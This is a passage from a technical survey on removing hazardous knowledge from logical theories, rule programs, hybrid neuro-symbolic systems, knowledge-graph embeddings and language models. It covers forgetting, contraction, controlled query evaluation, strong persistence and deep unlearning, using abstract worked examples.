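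Mother ≡ Woman ⊓ ∃hasChild.⊤.

A woman with a child is a parent, so she is a father or a mother, and she cannot be a father because fathers are men.

The theory defines Mother *explicitly*, because it implies that Mother is equivalent to a concept built from other symbols. It defines Mother *implicitly* if any two of its models that contain the same things and agree on Woman and hasChild also agree on who is a mother. Any symbol defined explicitly is also defined implicitly. By Beth's theorem, the converse holds in first-order logic, so whenever the other symbols fix the meaning of a symbol, some formula defines it in terms of them.

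*Padoa's method* shows that a symbol can't be defined from the others by finding two models of the theory that agree on the other symbols but disagree on that one. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) applies it to a theory of "taller than" and "tallest". The theory defines the tallest thing as the one that nothing is taller than, but "tallest" does not define "taller than", because two rankings can have the same thing at the top and differ below it. By our own calculation, one definition restores everything lost by forgetting "tallest", whereas forgetting "taller than" leaves only the information that exactly one thing is tallest.

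An ordinary reasoning program can run the test. We copy the ontology, rename H to H′ in the copy, and check whether the ontology and its copy together imply H ≡ H′. If they do, the ontology defines H. If we plan to forget several symbols, we rename all of them in the copy to test whether the symbols we keep define H. In ALC this takes one check on an ontology twice the size, which is far less work than deciding whether a uniform interpolant exists.

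For a propositional letter, dual forgetting gives the same answer. It keeps only the models in which the letter could have either value, so a theory defines the letter if and only if dual forgetting produces a contradiction. Dual forgetting of *h* in T does not produce one until the laboratory adds *b* → *h*.

The test shows that a definition exists but does not produce it. According to Jung and colleagues, the shortest explicit definition in ALC can be doubly exponentially long, and they know of no description logic reasoner that computes such definitions. These obstacles give a designer little protection, because an attacker does not have to write the definition out. Any known facts that imply it, such as the few axioms about parents in the example above, restore the ontology equally well.

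Beth's theorem can fail in logics that extend ALC. In a logic with nominals, or with axioms that make one role a special case of another, the symbols we keep may fix the meaning of H even though no concept built from them defines it. The copy test still detects this implicit definition.

Forgetting a concept can still leave a hazard behind when the concept passes the test, meaning that it has no definition. For example, if the ontology contains A ⊓ B ⊑ H in place of the definition, it does not define H, but forgetting H leaves the rule about A ⊓ B. We therefore need a second check, which we can do before computing the result of forgetting. We list the sentences that must not follow afterwards and test whether the *original* ontology implies them. Any implied sentence that does not contain H will survive. To use this check, someone first has to state the hazard in the vocabulary that will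 remain.

### Forgetting more symbols

If the hazard survives in other words, one reply is to forget those words too. To see the cost, we add five harmless axioms to the two about H:

- G ⊑ ∃madeBy.M: a useful product G comes from the same methods.
- V ⊑ ∃madeBy.N: a useful product V comes from other methods.
- M ⊑ S: the methods in M require supervision.
- A ⊑ W: everything in A carries a warning.
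- P ⊑ A: every P is an A.

The table shows what remains in ALC for six choices of symbols, by our own calculation. The last column counts the harmless axioms that still follow.

| Symbols to forget | What remains of the hazardous rule | Harmless axioms kept |
|---|---|---|
| H | A ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M | 5 of 5 |
| H and M | A ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.S | 3 of 5 |
| H and madeBy | nothing | 3 of 5 |
| H, M and madeBy | nothing | 2 of 5 |
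| H and A | P ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M | 3 of 5 |
| H and B | nothing | 5 of 5 |

Forgetting M makes the rule vaguer without removing it. The ontology now implies only that things in A ⊓ B are made by some method that requires supervision. The same is true of things in G, so the useful recipe has become as vague as the dangerous one. Forgetting madeBy instead removes the rule, but also removes all information about how to make anything. Even then, a logic that can express "somewhere" would keep one consequence of the rule, that if anything is both A and B, then something is in M.

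Forgetting A leaves the rule in place for P, because every P is an A. To remove the rule by forgetting concepts, we would also have to forget P and every other concept that the ontology places under A.

B is the best symbol to forget. The ontology has no other condition that makes something a B, and no harmless axiom contains B, so forgetting it removes the rule without losing harmless knowledge. Re-adding H ≡ A ⊓ B would not restore the rule. In general, a symbol with few other uses among a dangerous rule's conditions is a better first candidate for forgetting than the rule's conclusion. A designer with a large ontology can search for such a symbol automatically, but only after writing down the rule to remove and the knowledge to keep.

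Forgetting a larger set of symbols gives the same guarantee as forgetting H alone, but it removes all the knowledge that can't be stated without those symbols.

### Giving up sentences

A designer can also contract the ontology by the rule itself, A ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M, which guarantees that the rule no longer follows. All five harmless axioms can stay, because together they do not imply the rule. As with the laboratory's rules, someone must choose whether to give up the definition of H or the axiom about methods. The same recipe for a narrower class, P ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M, may still follow unless the designer lists it for removal too.

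### Filtering the answers

*Controlled query evaluation* leaves the ontology intact and restricts what users can learn from it. A *policy* specifies what must stay secret, and a *censor* determines which true answers the system may give, so that nobody can infer the secrets from them.

In Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, the example is a hospital that wants to conceal who its patients are. Older policies could only make a whole statement secret, such as "some patient is in this hospital". That is too strict, since everyone knows that hospitals have patients. Cima and colleagues therefore write policies with an operator K, which means "the user knows that":

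∀x (K ∃y (Patient(x) ∧ admitted(x, y)) → K⊥).

Nobody can know a contradiction, so this rule forbids the system from letting a user know that a particular person x is a patient in some department. But the user may still know that there are patients. If we replace K⊥ with K Consent(x), the system may reveal a patient's admission only if the user also knows that the patient has consented. Cima and colleagues call rules of this form *epistemic dependencies*.

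A policy often allows several censors. Suppose it forbids users from learning both the name and the date of birth of the same person. One censor could reveal Ann's name and another her date of birth. A censor is *optimal* if it cannot reveal anything more without violating the policy. To avoid an arbitrary choice, the system gives only the answers that hold under every optimal censor, so it reveals neither fact. This resembles a contraction that selects all the remainders, and it also withholds more than the policy requires.

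The filter can be quite precise in other cases. In *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues consider a company that shares data about its users' activities. The system does not confirm that a particular user who has not given consent engaged in a certain activity, but it does confirm that somebody did.

The strongest guarantee is *indistinguishability*. For any finite list of questions, some possible dataset without secrets would have given the same answers, so a user cannot tell from the answers whether the real data contains secrets. Cima and colleagues prove this for questions that join facts with "and", with ontologies written in DL-Lite, a simple description logic for large amounts of data.

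The guarantee that the answers could have come from data without secrets fails once questions may contain "or". In the example of Ann, every optimal censor reveals her name or her date of birth, so the system answers yes to "Is her name Ann, or is this her date of birth?" but does not confirm either part separately. No data without secrets would produce these answers, so the user knows that the system is withholding something. Cima and colleagues restore the guarantee with a stricter system that uses only the statements all optimal censors share.

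The filter can be slow to compute. For general policies of this kind, deciding whether to give an answer is *coNP-complete* in the size of the data, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. If the policy's rules do not depend on each other in a circle, the system can translate each question into an ordinary database query and answer it quickly. For richer ontologies, even choosing a censor can be impossible to automate. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2015) studies *view censors*, which specify what users may see, and proves that for ontologies in the rule language Datalog, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an optimal view exists.

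The framework of Cima and colleagues has a more serious limitation for hazardous knowledge. Its censor filters facts about individuals, and the policy has to hold even for a user who already knows all the general axioms. This suits a hospital, whose secrets concern particular patients. But A ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M is a general axiom, so the framework treats it as public. A designer could protect a recipe only by storing it as facts about individual materials and steps. The filter also doesn't protect against someone who copies the whole ontology or combines the answers with facts from elsewhere.

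### Publishing an obfuscated ontology

In software engineering, *obfuscation* makes a program harder for people to read without changing what it does, so that competitors cannot easily reconstruct its design. Ludwig and Konev propose using forgetting to obfuscate ontologies. Ontology developers often introduce auxiliary concepts to group other concepts, and they may regard this structure as their property. Forgetting the auxiliary concepts, as Ludwig and Konev did in their test on the lipid ontology, destroys most of the structure but leaves an ontology that gives the same answers about all the other concepts.

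Obfuscation therefore protects the ontology's design but leaves its content available. It might slow down someone reading the axioms one by one, but not someone querying the ontology with a reasoner. The extra length and lost structure also make the ontology harder for legitimate users to maintain. Obfuscation makes a hazard such as A ⊓ B ⊑ ∃madeBy.M easier to find if, as in the first example, it replaces two axioms with the rule that follows from them.

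### Dual-use knowledge

All these replies depend on our being able to separate the knowledge we want to remove from the knowledge we want to keep. *Dual-use* knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, makes this difficult in two ways.

The dangerous rule may share its symbols with useful knowledge. In the table, forgetting H and B worked because no harmless axiom contained B. Suppose we add B ⊑ R (everything in B is recyclable). Now A, B, madeBy and M all occur in harmless axioms, and forgetting any of them loses at least one of those axioms. We therefore cannot remove the rule by forgetting symbols and keep everything else, even though the harmless axioms do not imply the rule. Contraction can still remove the rule and keep the harmless axioms, because it removes a sentence without removing symbols from the vocabulary.

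A designer can tell whether this has happened without trying every set of symbols. Let U be the set of useful sentences, whose symbols must stay in the vocabulary. The designer forgets every symbol that does not occur in U and checks whether the dangerous rule still follows. Forgetting fewer symbols gives a stronger theory, so if the rule survives forgetting this largest permitted set, it survives forgetting any smaller one. If U includes B ⊑ R, it contains every symbol except H, and the rule survives.

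*Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (2020) uses a similar shortcut for databases. The owner of a database wants to publish views that are enough to answer a *utility query* but do not disclose the answer to a *secret query*. If there are useful views that reveal as little as possible, the owner needs to check only those, because if they disclose the secret, all the other useful views do too.

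The other difficulty arises when the useful knowledge U implies or includes the dangerous rule. A safety inspector may need to know which methods produce things with properties A and B because those things are dangerous. Every theory that implies U then also implies the rule, whether we obtain the theory by forgetting, contraction or any other change. A filter that must answer the inspector's questions also reveals the rule to everyone if it gives all users the same answers.

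Barez and colleagues see this conflict in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. They consider the removal of personal data the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. In a logical theory, facts about one person are also easier to separate from the rest than a general rule about materials and methods is. If legitimate users need the rule itself, the remaining option is to control who may use the theory.

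## Rule programs and systems that join rules to neural networks

Removing sentences from a rule program can add conclusions as well as remove them, whereas in all the logics covered so far it can only remove them. Systems with a neural part raise a different difficulty, because much of their information is stored in trained weights rather than in sentences.

### When removing an atom adds a conclusion

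*Answer set programming* is a widely used language for rule programs. Programmers use it for large search problems, such as finding a valid configuration of a product. A rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right, and "not *p*" means that the program cannot derive *p*. The letters are called *atoms*. Suppose a laboratory has one rule and one fact:

- *s* ← not *h* (a sample goes on the open shelf unless it is hazardous)
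- *h* (this sample is hazardous)

The program derives only *h*. If we delete the fact, it derives *s* and puts the sample on the open shelf.

To find a program's conclusions in general, we guess a set of atoms and test it. We drop every rule with a "not" condition that the guess violates, and remove the "not" conditions from the other rules. The guess is an *answer set* if it satisfies the simplified rules and no smaller subset of it does. A program can have one answer set, several or none.

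Now let the laboratory treat a sample as hazardous unless it has a clearance certificate, *c*:

- *h* ← not *c*
- *s* ← not *h*

The only answer set is {*h*}. If we add the fact *c*, the only answer set is {*c*, *s*}, so a certified sample goes on the open shelf. To forget *h*, we could delete both rules, but then adding *c* would no longer give *s*. We could instead cross out "not *h*" in the second rule, but this would put every sample on the open shelf. The correct result is

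*s* ← not not *c*.

The condition "not not *c*" is true if the guess contains *c*, even if we have not yet derived *c*. The simpler rule *s* ← *c* gives the same answers until we add *c* ← *s*, "whatever is on the open shelf has a certificate". The original program then has two answer sets, {*h*} and {*c*, *s*}. The rule with the double "not" also gives two, the empty set and {*c*, *s*}, but *s* ← *c* gives only the empty set, because *s* and *c* can be derived only from each other.

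A good result must therefore still match the original after the same rules are added to both, a requirement called *strong persistence*. Liberatore (2022) explains in *Abductive forgetting* that a program represents knowledge, and knowledge may grow. Let P be a program, V the atoms to forget, and F the result. For every set of rules R that contains no atom from V, F and P must have the same answer sets after R is added to each, ignoring the atoms in V.

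Forgetting under strong persistence can remove a safeguard. If a program's only rule is *s* ← not *h*, nothing in it derives *h*. Added rules may not mention *h*, so *h* can never become true, and forgetting it leaves the plain fact *s*. *When You Must Forget* (Gonçalves, Knorr and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the same form, in which forgetting an exception turns the rule it limited into a fact. The result is correct by the definition, but a laboratory that forgets the concept of a hazard in this way then permits everything it used to permit only when the hazard was absent.

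Delgrande and Wang's *A Syntax-Independent Approach to Forgetting in Disjunctive Logic Programs* drops such a rule instead. It applies Delgrande's definition of forgetting through consequences, using a logic in which adding rules never removes a consequence. Its algorithm resembles resolution, and forgetting one atom increases the program's size at most quadratically. The paper also states a theorem that forgetting preserves answer sets, but one of its examples contradicts this. Forgetting *q* in the program *p* ← not *q*, *r* ← *p* leaves only *r* ← *p*, which changes the only answer set from {*p*, *r*} to the empty set. If *p* is a permission, wrongly losing it may be safer than wrongly granting it.

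### Why strong persistence is sometimes impossible

Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite, in *You Can’t Always Forget What You Want*, prove that no method of forgetting achieves strong persistence for every program. Their proof uses four rules, which we call Q:

- *a* ← *p*
- *b* ← *q*
- *p* ← not *q*
- *q* ← not *p*

We can read *p* and *q* as two rival suspicions about a sample, and *a* and *b* as the corresponding precautions. Q has two answer sets, {*a*, *p*} and {*b*, *q*}. Suppose F is a strongly persistent result of forgetting *p* and *q*. Let F\* be the simplified rules we get from F when we test the guess {*a*, *b*}.

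1. Add *a* and *b* to Q as facts. Ignoring *p* and *q*, the only answer set is now {*a*, *b*}, so F must have it too when we add the same facts. Hence {*a*, *b*} satisfies F\*.
2. With nothing added, {*a*, *b*} is not an answer set of Q, so it must not be one of F. Some smaller set must therefore satisfy F\*, either the empty set, {*a*} or {*b*}.
3. It is not the empty set. If we add *a* ← *b* and *b* ← *a* to Q, then {*a*, *b*, *p*} is an answer set, so {*a*, *b*} must be one for F. But the empty set satisfies the two added rules, so if it also satisfied F\*, {*a*, *b*} would not be minimal.
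4. It is not {*a*}. If we add the fact *a* to Q, then {*a*, *b*, *q*} is an answer set, and the same argument applies. By symmetry, it is not {*b*} either.

No smaller set is left, so F does not exist.

Forgetting *p* alone is possible and, by our own calculation, gives *a* ← not *q*, *b* ← *q* and *q* ← not not *q*. The obstacle appears only when we then try to forget *q*. Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite also give an exact test for when a set of atoms cannot be forgotten. We will call the smaller sets that prevent a guess from being minimal its *blockers*. For the guess {*a*, *b*}, the list of blockers contains only {*a*} if *p* is true and only {*b*} if *q* is true. Forgetting is possible only if, for every guess that has such lists, one list is contained in all the others. Here neither list contains the other, so *p* and *q* cannot both be forgotten.

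### What to give up

An owner sometimes has to forget atoms even when strong persistence is impossible. Gonçalves and colleagues mention court orders to remove illegally acquired information and the European right to be forgotten. They study three ways to build a result in such cases, which amount to keeping only the blockers that all the lists share, keeping every blocker on any list, or choosing between these two case by case. The table shows the answer sets that each gives for Q and for a smaller program, *a* ← *p* and *p* ← not not *p*, from which we forget *p*. Ignoring the forgotten atoms, the original answer sets are {*a*} and {*b*} for Q, and the empty set and {*a*} for the smaller program.

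| Blockers kept | Result for Q | Result for the smaller program | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared ones only | {*a*}, {*b*}, {*a*, *b*} | ∅, {*a*} | new answer sets appear |
| all of them | {*a*}, {*b*} | ∅ | old answer sets vanish |
| shared ones if they form one of the lists, otherwise all | {*a*}, {*b*} | ∅, {*a*} | the order of forgetting and adding rules matters |

Adding the fact *a* to Q shows the last problem. The answer sets are then {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}, ignoring *p* and *q*. The case-by-case method keeps both if we add *a* before forgetting, but only {*a*} if we add it afterwards.

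Gonçalves and colleagues prove that strong persistence is equivalent to avoiding all three problems, so each method satisfies all but one part of it. If answer sets represent permitted plans, keeping only shared blockers is risky because it can permit a plan that the original rules excluded. The other two methods never do this, whatever rules someone adds later, and of those two, the case-by-case method loses fewer of the original plans.

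A designer can also limit what others may add. Jung and colleagues report that forgetting is always possible if later additions are only facts. For Q, our own calculation gives this result:

- *a* ← not *b*
- *b* ← not *a*
- *a* ← *b*, not not *a*
- *b* ← *a*, not not *b*

These rules match Q whichever of the facts *a* and *b* we add. They fail only if someone adds rules such as *a* ← *b* and *b* ← *a*, which step 3 of the proof used. The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to a deployed system with fixed rules that receives only new data. Jung and colleagues also mention an extended rule language in which strong persistence always holds.

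### Measuring the loss

Even when a result exists, a designer may want to know how much weaker it is than the original. Doherty and Szałas's *Techniques for Measuring the Inferential Strength of Forgetting Policies* measures this for classical theories by counting models. If all truth assignments are equally likely, a theory's probability is the share of assignments that satisfy it. For example, the paper's theory about Japanese, European and foreign cars has six propositional letters and 13 models, so its probability is 13/64, or about 0.20. A lower probability means that the theory rules out more assignments. The loss is the difference between the probabilities before and after forgetting.

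By the earlier model counts, the laboratory's classical theory T (*a* → *h*, *h* → *b* and *h* ∨ *c*) has a probability of 6/16 = 0.375. Forgetting *h* raises this to 10/16 = 0.625, while dual forgetting of *h* lowers it to 2/16 = 0.125.

Both gaps are 0.25. For a single letter and equally likely assignments, the two gaps are always equal, because wherever the theory is true for only one value of the letter, forgetting adds the other assignment to the models and dual forgetting removes the original one.

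The gaps can differ when some assignments are more likely than others. Suppose that the four letters are independent, that *h* is true with probability 0.1, and that the others are true with probability 0.5. T then has probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. The results of forgetting and dual forgetting do not contain *h*, so their probabilities stay at 0.625 and 0.125. The gap is now 0.35 for forgetting and 0.15 for dual forgetting. Most of the assignments that forgetting adds to T's models make *h* false, and these are now more likely.

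These numbers can help a designer choose which symbol to forget. With equal probabilities, forgetting *a* or *c* in T loses 0.125, half as much as forgetting *h* or *b*. For larger theories, Doherty and Szałas compute the probabilities with ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic rules. ProbLog can also estimate them from random samples.

They list information hiding among the uses of the measure, but a large loss does not mean that a hazard is gone. Take a propositional version of the earlier ontology, in which the properties *x* and *y* define the hazard *h*, and *m* is the method that makes it:

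*h* ↔ (*x* ∧ *y*), *h* → *m*.

By our count, 7 of its 16 assignments are models. As before, forgetting *h* preserves the dangerous rule, (*x* ∧ *y*) → *m*, which has 14 models, so the loss is 7/16, or about 0.44. Forgetting *y* removes the rule but leaves 10 models, so the loss is 3/16, or about 0.19. The measure weights every excluded assignment equally, whether or not it matters to safety, so it cannot replace a test for the rule.

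### Three places for a concept in a hybrid system

No published work appears to have applied logical forgetting to hazardous knowledge in a *neuro-symbolic* system, which combines rules with neural networks. The conclusions below about such systems therefore rest on definitions and small calculations, and nobody has tested them in practice.

Papi's *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* describes a *hybrid knowledge base*, an ontology combined with a set of trained classifiers. Each concept has its own yes-or-no classifier, and each role has a classifier for pairs. All the classifiers use the same list of attributes. In Papi's medical example, three classifiers test whether a patient is diabetic, male or pregnant, and an axiom states that no pregnant patient is male.

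The classifiers may violate the axioms. If one classifier outputs "pregnant" and another outputs "male" for the same attribute values, the framework assumes that no real patient has that combination of values and discards it. It discards as few combinations as possible.

In such a system, a concept like Hazardous can be present in the axioms, in its own classifier, and in the attributes that classifiers use to recognise it.

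Let A, H and B be the concepts "contains agent A", "hazardous" and "needs a sealed cabinet", with the axioms A ⊑ H and H ⊑ B. Three classifiers, one for each concept, can give eight patterns of answers. The axioms allow four of them: none of the concepts, B alone, H and B, or all three. Forgetting H leaves A ⊑ B, which allows those four and two more: H alone, and A and B without H.

Suppose a user asks for everything that contains agent A. Before forgetting, the system returns only items that all three classifiers accept. Afterwards, it also returns items that the classifier for H rejects if the other two accept them. Forgetting H in the axioms has added answers, much as deleting a fact did in the rule program. In an ordinary ontology, forgetting H lets us reinterpret H in any way that fits the axioms, but here the classifier has already fixed which items are in H.

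A designer could prevent the new answers by continuing to discard the same items. But the system discards an item in neither A nor B only if the classifier for H accepts it. Anyone who notices that such an item is missing therefore learns that the classifier, which was supposed to be forgotten, accepted it.

*Formal Reasoning with Learned Predicates* (Cima, Console and Papi) defines a hybrid knowledge base as having a classifier for each predicate in the ontology. Once the ontology no longer contains H, the knowledge base no longer includes the classifier for H. The classifier's trained weights still exist, and someone has to delete them separately, because forgetting computes a new set of axioms and doesn't change the network.

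Even this may not remove the ability to recognise hazards. One of Papi's future goals is to build new classifiers from queries that combine existing ones, without any training. If hazardous things are exactly those with properties X and Y, the deleted classifier can be replaced by a query for items that the classifiers for X and Y both accept. A definition of the hazard is therefore enough to restore both the classifier and the axioms. The query can also work without this definition in the ontology, if the deleted classifier happened to accept exactly the items that the other two both accept.

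Before deleting anything, a designer can check for such a replacement by searching for attribute values on which the old classifier and the combination disagree. If there are none, deleting the classifier achieves nothing. Tools for verifying neural networks can run this search over every possible input, but it can take a great deal of computation. For networks of a standard kind, Papi reports that answering queries is NP-complete if the axioms contain no roles, and much harder if they do. Her preliminary tests of query answering, which did not involve forgetting, ran in reasonable time on data of moderate size.

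Even if no combination of the other classifiers can replace the deleted one, someone with labelled examples can train a new classifier on the remaining attributes. In the simplest case, there are two yes-or-no attributes, and a thing is hazardous exactly when both are "yes". Four examples, one for each combination, are then enough to recover the deleted classifier completely. Removing one of the attributes would prevent this, but would also disable any useful classifier that needs it. The same conflict arises when a dangerous rule and a harmless axiom share a symbol.

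In Papi's framework, the classifiers share only their input. In many neural systems, the classifiers also share a large network that turns the input into a list of numbers, its *learned features*. Each concept then has its own small classifier that uses this list, and it may be only a thin final layer. Deleting the classifier for hazards leaves the learned features, which training may have shaped to separate hazardous things from harmless ones. No axiom contains these features, so no operation on the axioms can change them.

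### Deleted triples and trained vectors

This gap between stored sentences and trained numbers has been measured in knowledge graphs. A *knowledge-graph embedding* assigns a vector, a list of numbers, to every entity and relation in a graph. A formula uses these vectors to score how plausible a triple is, so the embedding can suggest missing facts. In a simple type of embedding, a triple is plausible if the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's vector. Suppose that a substance has the vector (1, 0), the relation madeBy has (0, 2), and a method has (1, 2). The first two vectors add up to the third, so the embedding rates the triple (substance, madeBy, method) as highly plausible. Deleting the triple from the graph doesn't change these vectors, so its score stays the same.

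In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) change the vectors without retraining. They estimate how the trained numbers would have differed if the deleted triples had never been in the training data. If *v* is the gradient of the training error on the deleted triples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total error, the estimated change is H⁻¹*v*. Computing this exactly would take too much time and memory on a large graph, so they approximate H with a simpler matrix and estimate *v* by shifting the numbers slightly in each direction and comparing the errors.

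They tested the method, ZeroFisher, on two standard graphs, FB15K237 and YAGO3-10, with three types of embedding. In the main experiments they deleted a random 5% of triples, entities or relations, and compared ZeroFisher's embedding with one retrained on the remaining data. They scored each embedding mainly by *mean reciprocal rank*. A correct answer scores 1 if the embedding ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

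For one type of embedding, RotatE, retraining on FB15K237 after deleting triples took 1,508 seconds, while ZeroFisher took 0.48 seconds. On a separate set of test facts, the original embedding scored 0.317, the retrained one 0.281 and ZeroFisher 0.271. Xiao and colleagues conclude from such results that their method comes close to retraining.

However, these scores measure how well the embedding predicts other facts, not whether it has lost the deleted ones. Another experiment, in which they deleted 10% of the triples, tested the deleted triples directly:

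| Facts tested | Original | After ZeroFisher | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K237, deleted triples | 0.517 | 0.488 | 0.325 |
| FB15K237, remaining triples | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.509 |
| YAGO3-10, deleted triples | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.280 |
| YAGO3-10, remaining triples | 0.559 | 0.558 | 0.577 |

On the deleted triples, ZeroFisher closed only about 15% of the gap between the original and the retrained embedding on FB15K237, and about 21% on YAGO3-10. By a stricter score, the share of correct answers ranked first, it closed about 39% and 23%. The embedding still predicted the deleted facts much better than one trained without them. For hazardous knowledge, the test on deleted facts matters more than the test on other facts.

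Retraining did not bring the score on deleted triples to zero either. Xiao and colleagues explain that a retrained embedding can predict some deleted triples from the rest of the graph, as it can other unseen facts. They add that the field has no strong measure of whether deleted data still influences a model's weights.

Randomly chosen triples also represent a concept poorly, because a concept's instances are related. *Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Schema* (Xiao, Ye and Hui, 2025) proposes a closer match, *schema unlearning*. Given a pattern, such as "a hazardous substance and the method that makes it", schema unlearning removes every instance of the pattern from the graph and makes the trained model forget them. Logical forgetting instead removes a symbol and keeps what follows from the facts.

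Combining the two operations therefore needs care. Suppose that a graph contains the triples (substance, madeBy, method) and (method, needs, reagent), and a rule says that anything made by a method requires whatever that method needs. Together, they imply the triple (substance, requires, reagent), which the graph does not list. If we forget madeBy, the result must keep this conclusion, so it now lists the triple explicitly. An embedding retrained on the new graph would then learn directly from a fact that was absent from its earlier training data. A designer who wants that fact gone has to remove it from the new graph before retraining.

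## Language models and facts that can be deduced again

A language model has no list of triples or axioms to edit. Its knowledge is in billions of trained numbers, and we examine that knowledge mainly by asking the model questions. Someone who wants the model to unlearn something may have one of three targets in mind. Suppose a web page in the training data states that a certain solvent needs a sealed cabinet.

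- To remove the influence of the *data*, a developer wants the model that training would have produced without that page.
- To remove the *fact*, the developer wants a model that does not know that the solvent needs a sealed cabinet, however many pages say so.
- To remove the *concept* of a hazardous substance, the developer wants a model that cannot tell which substances are hazardous or say anything about them as a class.

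### Retraining as the standard

For the influence of data, the standard is a model retrained from scratch without the data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore state the standard in terms of probabilities. Unlearning is *exact* if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining does. Developers can rarely achieve this for a large model, so most research settles for an approximation. One common version, which comes from a theory of privacy, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set E of possible models,

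Pr(the unlearned model is in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the retrained model is in E) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and let E be the models that answer a certain question correctly. If retraining produces such a model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce one between about 17% and 23% of the time.

By this standard, unlearning can remove too much as well as too little. If the fact that the solvent needs a sealed cabinet also appears on other pages, the retrained model will probably be able to state it, and so should the unlearned one. A model that refuses every question about the solvent therefore fails. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote. If this training makes the model better at mathematics in general, unlearning must remove whatever part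 of that skill a retrained model would lack, as well as stop the model from reproducing the solutions.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this first target. They argue that the training set and the data to remove determine the right result, whereas the right way to remove a fact or a concept depends on someone's policy. For example, they ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. In their view, someone has to choose how far the removal should spread, and using a knowledge graph or an ontology does not remove the need for this choice.

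They also think that the shared word has led researchers to misread test results. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, originally compared the unlearned model with a retrained one. Several later papers using TOFU drop the retrained model and count failures to answer, so a model that has only learned to withhold answers can score well. WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, measures how much worse a model does on questions about dangerous subjects, which Yoon and colleagues call capability suppression. It does not use a retrained model.

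*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) argues for extending unlearning from data to knowledge. It points out that the regulators, business customers and product teams who request unlearning usually have no access to the training data, so they can only ask for the removal of some knowledge or ability. Hazardous knowledge is another reason for the extension, because a developer who removes one document about a weapon, and perfectly matches a model retrained without it, may have made nobody safer if other documents contain the same information. Tan and Gong concede that knowledge is harder to specify than data. It comes in many forms, its boundaries are unclear, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of it is gone.

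A compromise is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues can accept this if each qualifier has its own guarantee and its own kind of test. The experiments below all concern facts or concepts and measure success by the model's answers, so they are not evidence that a method removes the influence of data.

### The logical definition as a specification

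Retraining a model without some of its data resembles deleting sentences from a theory, because in both cases a fact survives if it is also stated elsewhere. Removing a fact from a model resembles contraction, while removing a concept resembles forgetting a symbol.

Even for concepts, we cannot apply the logical definition directly to a language model. Forgetting *h* in T requires T's sentences and signature, but a language model has neither an explicit list of sentences nor a fixed signature. It may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, so it can be unclear whether it holds a given belief. People can also refer to a hazard by its name, by a description, in another language or by a newly invented word.

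The definition can still serve as a specification for unlearning. We could choose a finite set of questions, some of them about the concept, and record the model's answers before and after unlearning. If unlearning worked like forgetting, the model would lose all its information about the concept but keep every other answer, including those it had worked out using the concept. Ordinary tests check only that a model keeps *unrelated* facts. Forgetting "hazardous" would also preserve closely related facts, such as a solvent's need for a sealed cabinet.

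### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, have the opposite concern. They want to stop a removed fact from coming back through other facts that imply it. In their example, a model knows three facts about a family, which they write as triples:

1. (Camila, child, Wyatt): Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. (Wyatt, father, Xavier): Wyatt's father is Xavier.
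3. (Camila, husband, Xavier): Camila's husband is Xavier.

A rule connects them:

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

If a developer removes only fact 1, anyone who gets facts 2 and 3 from the model can deduce fact 1 again. Wu and colleagues call this kind of removal *superficial* unlearning.

Let K be the set of facts that the model knows and R the set of rules. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules add nothing new. A method that removes the facts in U *deeply* unlearns a fact k if the remaining facts and the rules do not imply k, that is, if k is not in Ω(K∖U, R). A removal set is *minimal* if removing it deeply unlearns k but removing any proper subset of it does not. The example has two minimal removal sets, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

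Minimal removal sets can differ in size. Suppose, in an extension of our own, that the model also knows

4. (Xavier, wife, Camila): Xavier's wife is Camila,

and that a second rule says that if X's wife is Y, then Y's husband is X. Removing facts 1 and 3 is no longer enough, because fact 4 restores fact 3. The minimal removal sets are now {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}.

Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall and accuracy. *Recall* is the share of a minimal removal set that the method has removed, using the set with the highest share. *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows. A method that removes facts 1 and 3 has removed half of {1, 2} and two thirds of {1, 3, 4}, so its recall is 2/3. Its accuracy is 100%, because the model still knows fact 2, the only fact outside {1, 3, 4}. Yet facts 2 and 4 still imply fact 1, which was meant to be forgotten. Whenever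 recall is below 1, the forgotten fact can still be deduced, because any removal that blocks every deduction of it must contain a complete minimal removal set.

Forgetting a symbol has a different effect on these facts. Forgetting the name Xavier leaves "someone is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father". Together with the first rule, this still implies that Camila's child is Wyatt. Forgetting preserves that conclusion because the conclusion does not mention Xavier, and would preserve it even if someone had already deleted fact 1 from the list.

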